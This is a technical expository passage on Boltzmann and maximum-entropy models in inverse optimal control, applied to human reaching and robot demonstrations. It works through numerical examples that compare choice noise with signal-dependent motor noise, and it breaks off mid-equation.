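# Boltzmann models of human behavior over continuous actions and trajectories

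## From choosing among options to choosing among trajectories

Inverse optimal control is the problem of inferring from behavior the costs that would account for it. Ordinary optimal control starts with a cost, a number that penalizes effort, delay, collisions or whatever else matters, and searches for the movement with the lowest total. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, credit the inverse problem to the engineer Rudolf Kalman and treat it as synonymous with inverse reinforcement learning, the usual name in machine learning. (Machine learning researchers tend to speak of rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.) Roboticists want such methods so that people can show a machine a task instead of programming it. Movement scientists want them because no instrument directly measures the cost a person is trying to keep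 low when moving an arm.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a household version, in which a robot arm with seven joints has to bring a cup from a shelf down to a kitchen table, with a laptop nearby. A person guides the arm through the movement by hand, and the robot records the trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of positions. For any trajectory, the robot can compute three features: the sum of squared velocities (a rough measure of inefficiency), the cup's distance from the table added up over time, and a penalty that accumulates while the cup is within a set radius of the laptop. The cost is a weighted sum of the three, with unknown weights. If the person takes a longer path that keeps the cup away from the laptop, a large weight on the laptop penalty would explain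 it.

The model has to allow for error, because nobody guides a seven-joint arm along an exactly optimal path. A model that required perfect optimality would assign probability zero to almost every real demonstration, whatever the weights. The usual assumption is instead that a movement's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises.

### Three routes past a laptop

Suppose for a moment that only three routes exist: over the laptop, close beside it, or wide around it. Each has a length and an exposure (how much the laptop is at risk), and the person's cost is length plus exposure times a laptop weight, here 1. The Boltzmann model gives option i the probability

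P(i) = exp(−β C_i) / Z, where Z = Σ_j exp(−β C_j).

C_i is the cost of option i. The precision β sets how strongly choice favors low cost, and the normalizing constant Z, also called the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. With invented but convenient numbers:

| Route | Length | Exposure | Cost | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 1.0 | 2 | 3.0 | 0.186 | 0.016 |
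| Close beside it | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.307 | 0.117 |
| Wide around it | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.506 | 0.867 |

At β = 0 all three routes have probability one third, and as β grows without limit the probability of the wide route approaches one. The probabilities depend only on differences in cost. At β = 1 the wide route is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely as the close one, and adding 10 to every cost would not change this ratio or any of the probabilities. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every cost, so observed behavior identifies only the product of β and the costs. Bobu and colleagues address this by fixing the length of the weight vector at one.

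A low β can mean that the demonstrator was unsteady, or that they flawlessly pursued an aim the designers left out. β therefore reflects the designers' choice of features as well as the person's care or skill. When Bobu and colleagues gave their system a simulated perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, it recovered the right weights with a high β. A real person's demonstration of the same task also gave the right weights, but with a lower β. They then simulated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, which was not among the system's three features. The system assigned almost equal probability to all weights and gave the lowest values of β the most probability.

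*LESS is More* (2020), by Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, traces the Boltzmann model to Luce's choice axiom, a rule from mathematical psychology. Under this rule, the probability of choosing an option is its desirability divided by the summed desirability of all available options. Setting desirability equal to the exponential of reward gives the Boltzmann model. Luce had discrete options in mind, whereas movements vary continuously.

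Before doing any calculus, a modeler must decide what counts as an option. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) treats the entire path as the option, as does the Boltzmann model over trajectories. The paper justifies the exponential form on the grounds that it is the maximum-entropy distribution, the least committed one that still matches the observed features. In its example, three equally good paths lead from A to B, and two of them share a first segment. If the traveler chooses among whole paths, each has probability one third. If the traveler instead chooses afresh at every fork, with the same costs and precision, the path that branches off alone has probability one half and the other two have a quarter each.

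For continuous movement the sum becomes an integral. Writing ξ for a trajectory and C(ξ) for its cost,

p(ξ) = exp(−β C(ξ)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−β C(ξ′)) dξ′.

Now p is a density, so any single trajectory has probability zero. Only a region of trajectories, such as all those that pass within five centimeters of the laptop, has a probability we can compare with data. The integral runs over every movement the arm could physically make.

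### What the normalizing constant does

Someone who only wants to know which of two movements is likelier under a known cost can forget about Z, since it cancels in the ratio. Learning the cost is another matter. Let Φ(ξ) stand for the features of a demonstrated trajectory and θ for the weights, so that the cost is θ·Φ(ξ). The log-likelihood of one demonstration is

log p(ξ | θ) = −β θ·Φ(ξ) − log Z(θ).

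Z has to be kept when estimating θ because it depends on θ, even though it does not depend on which trajectory the person chose. Without the second term, the best fit would set every weight to zero, which would give every demonstration zero cost without explaining why the person chose it.

Suppose the person in the three-route example takes the wide route. Its exposure is zero, so its cost is 2 whatever the laptop weight, and the first term of the log-likelihood contains no information about how much the person minds risking the laptop. All of that information comes from Z, through the costs of the two routes the person did not take. At β = 1, raising the laptop weight from 0 to 1 increases those costs, which lowers Z from 0.726 to 0.267 and raises the probability of the wide route from 0.186 to 0.506. Taking the wide route is therefore evidence that the person cares about the laptop.

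Differentiating gives the general rule. The derivative of log Z with respect to the weights is −β times the average of the features under the model, so

gradient of the log-likelihood = β × (features expected under the model − features demonstrated).

Ziebart and colleagues write this difference the other way round because they work with rewards, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still relies on it. In the example, the demonstrated exposure is 0 and the expected exposure is 1.32 when the laptop weight is 0, so the weight should go up. At a weight of 1, the expected exposure is still 0.68, so the weight should go up further. If the person only ever went wide, the weight would grow without limit, which is one reason to want more than one demonstration. If the person goes wide three times and close beside the laptop once, the average demonstrated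 exposure is 0.25, and the fitted laptop weight is about 2.0, where the expected exposure is also 0.25. The fitted model gives a probability of 79% to the wide route, 17% to the close one and 4% to the route over the laptop, which this person never took.

Ziebart and colleagues point out that the problem is convex for a weighted-sum cost and deterministic dynamics, so a gradient method cannot get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global. The difficulty is in computing the features expected under the model, which are an average over all trajectories, weighted by their probability under the model. Trajectory optimizers are quite good at finding the single lowest-cost trajectory, but that does not give this average.

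### Why a grid fails

The average can be computed for a road network. Ziebart and colleagues modeled the roads around Pittsburgh as more than 300,000 segments and fitted route preferences to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers. They could not list every route, because the number of routes grows very quickly with their length, but routes that pass through the same junction have the same possible continuations from there. Z at a junction is therefore a sum over the segments leaving it, where each term is the exponential of the segment's negative cost times Z at the junction at its far end. A computer can calculate these values backward from the destination, so the amount of computation grows with the number of segments instead of the number of routes. The fitted model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 79% of the distance on average, compared with 72% for a baseline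 that predicted the fastest route. Ziebart and colleagues still maximized the likelihood over a smaller class of reasonably good paths, partly for speed.

An arm has no equivalent of a road map to limit its possible trajectories to a finite set. The obvious way to get a finite set is to use a grid that allows each joint ten positions and divides the movement into 20 time steps. For an arm with seven joints, each trajectory is then described by 140 numbers with ten possible values each, which gives 10^140 trajectories.

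The backward recursion avoids listing trajectories, but it still needs an entry for each of the arm's 10^7 configurations. The efficiency feature compares each configuration with the next, so every time step involves up to 10^14 pairs. Ten positions per joint is also a very crude grid. A joint with 180 degrees of travel would move in jumps of 18 degrees, which is too coarse for judging how close a cup came to a laptop. With 100 positions per joint, there are up to 10^28 pairs. Levine and Koltun (2012) state in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* that, in general, the computation needed to find Z this way grows exponentially with the dimension of the state.

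Seven is also a small number of joints. In *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning*, Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson (2016) learned cost functions from motion capture of pairs of people reaching for parts in a shared workspace. They described one reach, lasting about a second, by 23 joint angles at 100 moments, or 2,300 numbers. On the ten-level grid, such a body has 10^23 possible configurations at each moment, and a reach is a sequence of 100 of them.

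People therefore approximate Z. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, call estimating Z the main computational challenge of the approach and regard the exact recursion as practical only in small, discrete problems. The problem remains in newer work on human reaching. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the method ideally needs all possible trajectories, "which is impossible", and *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) lists the partition function as a key challenge. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) describes the main ways to approximate Z, including the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around one trajectory, and estimation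 from samples. For the cup and the laptop, Bobu and colleagues replaced the integral with a sum over 1,500 trajectories, each optimized for randomly drawn weights. They say this choice of samples has no theoretical justification but worked well in practice.

### One case with an exact answer

When the cost is quadratic, the integral has a closed form. Let x be the signed error, in one dimension, between the hand's final position and the target, and let the cost be kx²/2, where k sets how quickly the cost grows. The Boltzmann density is then proportional to exp(−βkx²/2), which is a Gaussian centered on the target with variance 1/(βk). Its normalizing constant is √(2π/(βk)). With β = 4 and k = 1, the variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5.

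We can also estimate βk from a set of observed errors. The likelihood is highest when 1/(βk) equals their mean square, so small errors imply a large βk. As with the three routes, we cannot tell from the data whether the person cares a great deal (large k) or chooses very consistently (large β).

Two quantities do all the work, and both carry over to whole trajectories. The gradient is the slope of the cost at the observed point, here kx. It is zero at the bottom of the valley, and for a valley of given steepness it grows with distance from the bottom. The Hessian is the curvature, here k, and describes how sharply the valley walls rise. The log-likelihood of an observed error is, up to a constant,

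−β × (slope)² / (2 × curvature) + ½ log(curvature).

A cost function scores well if the observed behavior lies near the bottom of a narrow valley. Levine and Koltun interpret trajectories the same way, but in terms of reward peaks. For the arm trajectory described by 140 numbers, the gradient is a list of 140 slopes, and the Hessian is a 140 by 140 table of curvatures, which record how the slope in one direction changes as the trajectory shifts in another. A computer can easily handle the table's 19,600 entries. However, the slopes and curvatures at one point determine the integral only if the cost is quadratic. The cost is not quadratic when there is a laptop in the arm's way, and it may have a second valley on the far side of the laptop.

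### Two explanations of the same spread

The endpoints in the Gaussian example could also come from a person whose choices are not random at all. Suppose a second person always aims for an error of exactly zero, but their hand lands off target by a Gaussian random amount with standard deviation 0.5. The two people's endpoints would have identical distributions, so no amount of data from this one condition could tell them apart.

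Changing the conditions can help distinguish choice noise from motor noise. Suppose an experimenter makes the penalty for misses four times as large, so that k goes from 1 to 4. If the scatter comes from choice and β stays at 4, the standard deviation halves to 0.25. If it comes from the hand, and the person makes the same movement as before, the standard deviation stays at 0.5. Suppose the experimenter instead keeps the penalty fixed and asks for a movement that takes commands twice as large. Choice noise under the same endpoint penalty predicts no change. Motor noise that grows in proportion to the command, as measured human motor noise roughly does, predicts a standard deviation of 1.0. In practice, neither comparison is this clean. A person who learns that misses are penalized more heavily may slow down, which reduces the commands and therefore the motor noise, or may concentrate harder,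 which looks like a change in β. Experimenters have to control at least the speed of the movement before they can infer much about the source of the spread.

If the robot sees a scatter of 0.5 from the first person, it can infer that βk is 4. It can infer nothing about k from the same scatter in the second person, who would aim at zero for any positive k.

There are two main accounts of why people's movements vary. In the first, the variability is choice noise: people select among movements with probabilities that depend on cost, as in the Boltzmann model. In the second, people act as well as they can, but their senses and muscles are imprecise. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, use the second account to infer costs from movement. They model a person who minimizes expected cost knowing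 that larger motor commands and stronger sensory signals are noisier, and they look for the costs that make the observed trajectories most probable. Both kinds of noise could occur in the same reaching movement.

Four questions affect which account to use and how far to trust the inferred costs. The first is whether the continuous softmax (another name for the Boltzmann density) has a definite meaning. The dξ in its integral presupposes a reference measure, which sets how much weight each region of trajectory space gets before costs enter, and this measure can depend on the coordinates used. The second is how accurately Laplace and sampling methods estimate the integral, which nobody can compute exactly. The third is what measurements of people's movements, across changes in stakes, speed and effort, indicate about the source of the variability. The fourth is how much the inferred costs shift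 when the noise model is wrong, which already matters for published claims about people. For example, *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a single time-varying cost, dominated by joint acceleration, reproduces reaches across all its subjects and postures, and it interprets the acceleration term partly as a way of limiting signal-dependent noise.

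## The case for treating human variability as noise in choice

Many rules would make lower-cost movements more likely. For instance, probability could fall with the inverse square of cost, or people could choose uniformly among all movements within ten percent of the lowest cost. Defenders of the Boltzmann model have two arguments for the exponential, one about what an observer may conclude from demonstrations and the other about how much effort it takes a person to behave consistently.

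### The least committed distribution

The person in the earlier example goes wide around the laptop three times and close beside it once, for an average exposure of 0.25. An observer could copy the demonstrations and assign 75% probability to the wide route and 25% to the close one. But assigning 87.5% to the wide route and 12.5% to the route over the laptop gives the same average exposure, as does any mixture of these two distributions. Ziebart and colleagues designed their method to address this ambiguity. Earlier methods required only that a learned policy (a rule for choosing actions) match the demonstrated features, and when demonstrations are imperfect, many mixtures of policies match them.

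They take the matching distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The two candidates above have entropies of 0.56 and 0.38. The highest entropy that any matching distribution can reach is 0.62, and the distribution that reaches it is the Boltzmann model already fitted to this person. (Matching the average length as well would change nothing, because in this example a route's exposure determines its length.)

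The general derivation is short. We maximize −∫ p log p dξ while requiring that the average features equal the demonstrated ones and that p integrates to one. With a multiplier λ for each feature and another, μ, for the total probability, setting the derivative with respect to p(ξ) to zero gives

−log p(ξ) − 1 − λ·Φ(ξ) − μ = 0, and therefore p(ξ) = exp(−λ·Φ(ξ)) / Z.

The multipliers λ are the cost weights times β, and Z absorbs the two constants. The exponential comes from the logarithm in the entropy, and the weighted sum of features comes from choosing to match their averages.

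Ziebart and colleagues justify maximizing entropy by arguing that any other distribution matching the observed feature averages would favor some paths for reasons the features do not supply. A more formal defense treats prediction as a game in which a forecaster states probabilities and an adversary then picks the true distribution from those with the observed feature averages. If the forecaster's penalty is the negative log of the probability given to what happens, the maximum-entropy distribution keeps the worst-case penalty as low as possible. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) extends this guarantee to people who act step by step in a random environment.

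Matching the demonstrator's average features also lets a robot do as well as the demonstrator, by the demonstrator's own standard, even if it has the weights wrong. This holds when the demonstrator's true cost is a weighted sum of the features, because two behaviors with the same average features then have the same average cost, whatever the weights are.

This argument concerns the observer. It would lead to the same distribution for a demonstrator whose hand shook, as long as the observer knew only the feature averages. To claim that people actually choose this way, we need a reason for them to leave some of their behavior to chance.

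### What consistency costs

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, offer such a reason. In their example, an antelope has to pick a direction in which to flee, but a predator would catch it before it had compared every possible path. On their account, a decision maker starts from a default behavior p₀ and incurs a penalty for departing from it. They require that the penalty for narrowing down the possibilities depend only on how probable the remaining ones were, that the penalties for successive narrowings add up, and that less probable outcomes carry larger penalties. If the remaining possibilities had probability p, the penalty must then be −(1/β) log p. They compare this to pushing a gas molecule into one part of a box, where confining it to a quarter of the volume takes twice as much work as confining it to half.

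Ortega and Braun write in terms of gains. In terms of costs, the person chooses p to minimize

average cost + (1/β) × KL(p‖p₀), where KL(p‖p₀) = Σ p log(p/p₀).

The KL divergence is zero when p equals the default and grows as p differs more from it. The solution is p = p₀ exp(−βC)/Z, which is the Boltzmann model weighted by the default. In the continuous case, the default is the reference measure.

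With the three routes, an even default and β = 1, always going wide has a route cost of 2 and an information cost of log 3, or 1.10, for a total of 3.10. Picking evenly has an average route cost of 2.5 and no information cost. The Boltzmann probabilities from the earlier table have an average route cost of 2.34 and an information cost of 0.08, and their total of 2.42 is the lowest possible. The person still goes over the laptop now and then because ruling it out completely would raise the information cost by more than it lowered the average route cost. When β rises to 4, the information cost of any given set of probabilities falls to a quarter of its earlier value, and always going wide has a total of 2.27, close to the optimum of 2.24.

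β now has a meaning beyond the fit to data. It describes how much deliberation the person can afford, and as it falls to zero the person simply acts by default. The default need not be even. Someone who out of habit reaches over the laptop 80% of the time, and splits the rest between the other routes, would still do so 65% of the time at β = 1, but only 11% of the time at β = 4.

The neuroscientist Emanuel Todorov reached the same mathematics from control theory. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, lets the controller reshape the probabilities of the next state directly and charges it the KL divergence from what would happen without control. If ℓ(x) is the cost of being in state x and v(x) is the lowest total cost from there on, then

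v(x) = ℓ(x) + min over p of { KL(p‖p₀) + average of v(x′) under p }.

The best p(x′) is proportional to p₀(x′|x) exp(−v(x′)). Substituting this back and writing z = exp(−v) gives

z(x) = exp(−ℓ(x)) Σ p₀(x′|x) z(x′).

The equation no longer contains a minimization and is linear in z. It is nearly the same backward sum that works on a road network, with each continuation weighted by its probability under the default. *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* gives the version for continuous states, where an integral replaces the sum.

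This formulation also makes effort quadratic in the control command, as many movement models assume. If the hand drifts with variance σ² without control, and control shifts its average next position by u without changing the variance, the KL divergence is u²/(2σ²). The drift variance sets the weight on effort, so a modeler can no longer choose the effort penalty and the noise separately.

*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* applies the same penalty to a model of decision making in the brain. The decision maker earns reward minus λ times the divergence from a default policy, where λ plays the role of 1/β. This gives choice noise a possible psychological basis, but it is difficult to check because researchers cannot measure the penalty directly. In practice, they estimate β from the same variability that it should explain.

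### When outcomes are random too

So far, the person has known where each movement would lead. Suppose they can carry the cup wide around the laptop at a cost of 3, or take a shortcut past a loose cable. The shortcut costs 1 if the cup passes cleanly and 101 if the cable snags it, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Its average cost is 51, so hardly anyone should take it.

Extending the Boltzmann model by multiplying exp(−cost) for each trajectory by the probability of its random events can produce impossible predictions. At β = 1, the wide route gets a weight of 0.050, the clean shortcut 0.184, and the snagged shortcut almost zero. The model then predicts a clean pass 79% of the time, even though the cable would snag half of all attempts. Ziebart and colleagues used this formula in 2008 as an approximation for settings where randomness has little effect on behavior. *A Primer on Maximum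 Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) uses a similar shortcut to show that the formula predicts reckless behavior in other settings. The formula adds only log 2 to the cost of a clean pass here, as if the person could choose to avoid the snag.

They trace the fault to the entropy. The entropy of whole trajectories includes the randomness of the world as well as the randomness of the person's choices, so maximizing it favors actions with uncertain outcomes. The remedy is causal entropy, which Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, developed for settings that reveal information over time. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty of each action given only what the person knows when taking it. Maximizing it subject to the same feature averages leads to a recursion that runs backward from the end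 of the movement. Writing c for the cost of one step and setting β = 1 (for any other precision, multiply every cost by β),

Q(s, a) = −c(s, a) + average of V(s′) over the possible next states s′,

V(s) = log ∫ exp(Q(s, a)) da,

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the model afterward. The policy π is a density over actions and must integrate to one, so exp(V(s)) must equal the integral of exp(Q(s, a)) over actions. V(s) is therefore the log of the normalizing constant for one state at one time step. If the actions are discrete, a sum replaces the integral, and *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives both forms. Q averages over outcomes before the exponential is taken, so bad outcomes get their full weight. The shortcut has a Q of −51 and the wide route has a Q of −3, so the probability of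 taking the shortcut is about e^−48.

If the dynamics are deterministic, all the V terms except the first cancel when we multiply the policy's probabilities along a trajectory. The product is exp(−total cost)/Z, where log Z is V at the starting state. This is the Boltzmann model over whole trajectories. We can check this on the three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first segment. Ignoring the common cost, V is log 2 where the shared segment ends, because two continuations remain, and 0 on the lone path. The traveler takes the shared segment with probability two thirds and then chooses either continuation with equal probability, so each path has probability one third.

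The less appealing split of one half, one quarter and one quarter arises if we value each action by its single best continuation instead of by V. Ziebart and colleagues tested that rule on their taxi data. Its most likely routes matched the drivers' routes for 77.3% of the distance, compared with 78.8% for the maximum-entropy model. The average log probabilities differed more, at −7.91 for the rule and −6.85 for the maximum-entropy model. For these drivers, counting all the continuations described the variety of routes better but hardly changed the best single guess.

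### One reach, worked through

In a linear-quadratic problem, the integral for V has a closed form at every step. Suppose V at the next step is quadratic in the state. The next state depends linearly on the current state and the command u, plus perhaps some Gaussian noise, so Q is quadratic in u and we can complete the square:

Q(s, u) = −½ (u − u*)ᵀ H (u − u*) + terms without u.

Here u* is the command that minimizes the expected cost from now until the end of the movement (the cost-to-go), and H is the curvature of that cost with respect to the command. Taking the exponential and restoring the precision β gives a Gaussian density with mean u* and covariance (βH)⁻¹. Since H is the same in every state, the log of the integral only adds a constant. V is therefore quadratic at this step too, and the same argument applies one step earlier. Ziebart and colleagues give the matrix recursion for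 Q and V.

When the costs are quadratic, no approximation is needed. The average command is the one that ordinary optimal control would prescribe, and the person's commands vary most around it where errors add least to the cost.

A reach with a single step shows all of this in one line of algebra. A hand starts at a signed distance x from its target, and a command u moves it by u, so it finishes at x + u. The person dislikes both missing and exerting effort:

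cost = q(x + u)² + ru² = (q + r)(u + qx/(q + r))² + a term without u.

The command is therefore Gaussian with mean −qx/(q + r) and variance 1/(2β(q + r)). With q = r = β = 1, the mean is −x/2 and the standard deviation is 0.5.

| q | r | β | Starting distance x | Mean command | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | −5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 | −20 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 10 | −5 | 0.25 |
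| 9 | 1 | 1 | 10 | −9 | 0.22 |

When q = r, the hand stops halfway on average, because effort matters as much as accuracy. A larger q brings it closer to the target. But x appears only in the mean, so a person starting 40 units away issues commands that are on average four times as large as those of a person starting 10 units away, while the scatter in their commands is the same.

### What the account predicts

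Raising the stakes should make people more consistent. Levine and Koltun describe the model's expert as more deterministic when the stakes are high and more random when the alternatives have similar values. In the one-step reach, multiplying both costs by four halves the standard deviation, as it did for the endpoint errors. "Stakes" here means how steeply the cost changes from one action to another, so a flat fee for taking part would not affect consistency.

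This prediction is precise only if β stays constant across conditions, but on the information-cost account a person might well deliberate more when more is at stake. If researchers fit a new β to each condition, the model can fit almost any change in overall spread.

People should also vary widely in whatever the cost ignores. Suppose two joints share the reach, the hand finishes at x + u₁ + u₂, and the cost is (x + u₁ + u₂)² + 0.02(u₁² + u₂²). At β = 1, the commands have a standard deviation of 0.5 along the direction in which both joints move the hand the same way, and 5 along the direction in which one joint cancels the other. Many combinations of the two joints hit the target about equally well, and only the small effort term limits how far the combinations spread.

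The spread should also stay the same as the command grows, provided the curvature stays fixed. This is the prediction that most clearly separates choice noise from motor noise. On a real arm, however, the curvature can change with posture, so moving the target farther away may change the curvature as well as the size of the command.

### What it offers in practice

Much of the model's appeal is practical rather than psychological. It describes all of a person's variability with one number, β, which modelers often absorb into the cost weights. They don't have to measure how noisy the demonstrator's muscles or eyes are. For GPS records of taxi drivers, it isn't obvious what such a measurement would be.

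The model can also handle imperfect demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer point out that it can treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so any set of demonstrations has some probability even if no interesting reward function makes them optimal. A method that looks for costs under which the demonstrations are optimal can then fail badly. Ziebart and colleagues tested both approaches on a simulated helicopter. They generated five poor attempts at hovering, each 100 time steps long, by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions, and then learned costs from them. Under the true cost, the controller built on the maximum-causal-entropy costs did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better, while the controller from the rival method, maximum margin planning, did poorly. The test favored the model, since the quadratic costs suited it and the errors came from noise in the selection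 of actions. A human pilot may make other kinds of errors, which this test didn't cover.

A third use is prediction. The model assigns a probability to every route, so an observer can use Bayes' rule to infer a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. Ziebart and colleagues proposed using such predictions to warn drivers about traffic ahead without asking them for their destination.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) still defines the maximum-entropy objective as expected reward plus a temperature times the policy's entropy. The method is also used where no human movement is involved. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to learn controllers for a stirred tank reactor and a bioreactor, with operating data from existing control loops as the demonstrations. An industrial control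 loop doesn't deliberate, so the exponential can't reflect limits on deliberation there and is useful as a statistical tool. The same convenience may explain much of its popularity in robotics, so that popularity is weak evidence that people's movements vary because their choices do.

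## The case for treating human variability as noise in sensing and movement

Even someone who always picked the best available movement would not repeat it exactly. Wolpert Lab's *Motor planning* gives the example of darts, which spread around the bullseye even when the player always aims for it. On the noise account, this spread comes from imprecise senses and muscles, and people allow for that imprecision when they plan.

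In *Noise in the nervous system*, Faisal, Selen and Wolpert define noise as random disturbance that is not part of a signal. Trial-to-trial variability more broadly covers any difference between responses across repetitions of the same experiment. An observer of reaching movements sees only the variability.

### Planning for a noisy body

Early theories tried to explain the average movement. *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning* describes these models, in which a planner chooses a single ideal trajectory by minimizing a quantity such as jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The models reproduce the bell-shaped rise and fall of hand speed during a reach. But it isn't obvious why people would minimize jerk, and the models don't predict the variability in people's movements.

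In *Signal-dependent noise determines motor planning* (1998), Harris and Wolpert started from the physiological assumption that the noise in a motor command grows with its size. They proposed that people choose the trajectory whose final position varies least.

A simple example shows why this favors smooth movement. Suppose a hand has to travel 10 units, and a command of size u moves it by u with a random error of 10%. A single command of 10 gives a final position with a standard deviation of 1.0. Ten commands of 1 with independent errors give a standard deviation of only 0.32, because their variances add up to 10 × 0.01. An uneven split is worse than an even one: commands of 9 and 1 give 0.91, while two commands of 5 give 0.71. None of this would hold if every command had the same noise whatever its size. Each extra command would then add as much noise as the first, and one big command would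 be best. (A real arm has mass, so the muscles must first accelerate it and then brake it, and the best schedule is not an even split.)

Smoothness thus follows from the goal of hitting the target, without a separate preference for it. This also explains why haste reduces accuracy, since faster movements need larger commands. Harris and Wolpert report that their theory predicts the paths of both arm movements and saccades, the rapid jumps of the eyes. With the same assumption about noise, it also reproduces Fitts' law, which relates the duration of a movement to the distance and size of the target, and the way people slow down around curves when drawing. However, most of these findings concern average movement, and a model that simply penalizes jerk can match some of them too.

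### Which errors are worth correcting

Harris and Wolpert's planner sets its commands in advance, but people can see and feel a movement going wrong and correct it. In a review of the field, Todorov (2004) describes a shift from optimizing desired trajectories to optimizing feedback control laws, which are rules for choosing each command based on the latest information.

In *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002), Todorov and Jordan used such rules to explain why people achieve their goals reliably yet rarely repeat the details of a movement. In their account, an optimal controller corrects only errors that interfere with the goal. They named this the minimal intervention principle in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* (2002).

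In the earlier example of a reach shared by two joints, only the sum of their movements affects the hand. Suppose noise pushes each joint off by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 1, and the person can see both errors and has time for one correction. The best correction minimizes the expected squared error of the hand plus 0.02 times the squared corrections at the joints, each of which has 10% noise. It reduces the standard deviation of the hand's position from 1.41 to about 0.10. The standard deviation of the difference between the two joints' errors stays at about 1.4, because that difference does not move the hand. Removing it would take effort and add noise without bringing the hand closer to the target.

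This pattern is not evidence against choice noise, however, because the Boltzmann model also predicts wide variation in whatever the cost ignores.

### The one-step reach with a noisy hand

The standard model for feedback control is linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG), which assumes linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise of constant size. It is popular because a computer can solve it quickly. In 2005, Todorov listed three ways in which the assumptions that allow this speed are unrealistic. Muscles and joints are nonlinear, people's goals are unlikely to be quadratic everywhere, and the size of noise in the body depends on the signal. He considered the third problem especially serious, so he extended the model to make motor noise grow with the command and sensory noise grow with the quantity sensed, as in Weber's law of perception. Later work on how people handle complex objects builds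 on this controller. For example, *Body Mechanics, Optimality, and Sensory Feedback in the Human Control* adds a sensory delay of 50 milliseconds.

The one-step reach from the discussion of choice noise shows what changes. From a starting distance x, a command u now moves the hand by u + 0.1uε, where ε is a standard Gaussian random number. With the same weights q on missing and r on effort, the expected cost is

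q(x + u)² + (r + 0.01q)u².

The noise has the same effect as an additional effort penalty of 0.01q, because a larger command brings a larger average squared error. The best command is

u* = −qx / (q + r + 0.01q).

With q = r = 1, this is −0.4975x, slightly short of the −0.5x that a person with a perfectly precise hand would choose. The planner moves slightly less far to reduce the noise. The table compares the resulting movements with those of a person who has a precise hand but choice noise with β = 1.

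| q | r | x | Choice noise: mean | Choice noise: standard deviation | Motor noise: mean | Motor noise: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | −5.00 | 0.50 | −4.98 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 40 | −20.00 | 0.50 | −19.90 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | −5.00 | 0.25 | −4.98 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | −9.00 | 0.22 | −8.92 | 0.89 |

At a distance of 10 with equal weights of 1, telling the two people apart would take a very large number of reaches. At a distance of 40, motor noise produces four times the spread of choice noise. When both weights rise to 4, the person with motor noise moves exactly as before. In the last row, where accuracy matters nine times as much as effort, the predicted spreads change in opposite directions. The person with motor noise reaches further, which requires a larger command and therefore produces more scatter. In a longer movement, they could limit this scatter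 by spreading the command over more time.

The command is shortened only because the noise is signal-dependent. Noise of a constant size would add the same amount to the expected cost of every command and leave the best one unchanged. *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models* (Karg, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) derives the general result for whole movements. In the LQG model, the average trajectory depends only on the costs, but with signal-dependent noise it also depends on the noise levels. A researcher who wants to infer costs from average movements alone therefore has to know how noisy the person is.

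Sensory noise can produce a similar spread. Suppose the hand is precise but the person misjudges the starting distance by 10%. The command is about half the misjudged distance, so the endpoints have a standard deviation of about 0.5 at a distance of 10 and about 2.0 at 40. An observer cannot distinguish sensory noise from motor noise when each reach has only one command. The two differ over a longer movement because people can see and correct a motor error, but they act on a misjudgment until new information arrives.

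### Inferring costs by tracking a belief

Todorov's model predicts movements from costs. Schultheis and colleagues turned it around to infer costs from movements. Their model of the person has three parts. The state x_t, which includes quantities such as the hand's position and velocity, evolves as

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + V ξ_t + Σ_i ε_{t,i} C_i u_t.

A describes how the state changes without a command, and B describes what a command does. The term with V is motor noise of constant size, and the terms with C_i grow with the command. The person does not see the state directly and receives only an observation,

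y_t = H x_t + W ω_t + Σ_i δ_{t,i} D_i x_t,

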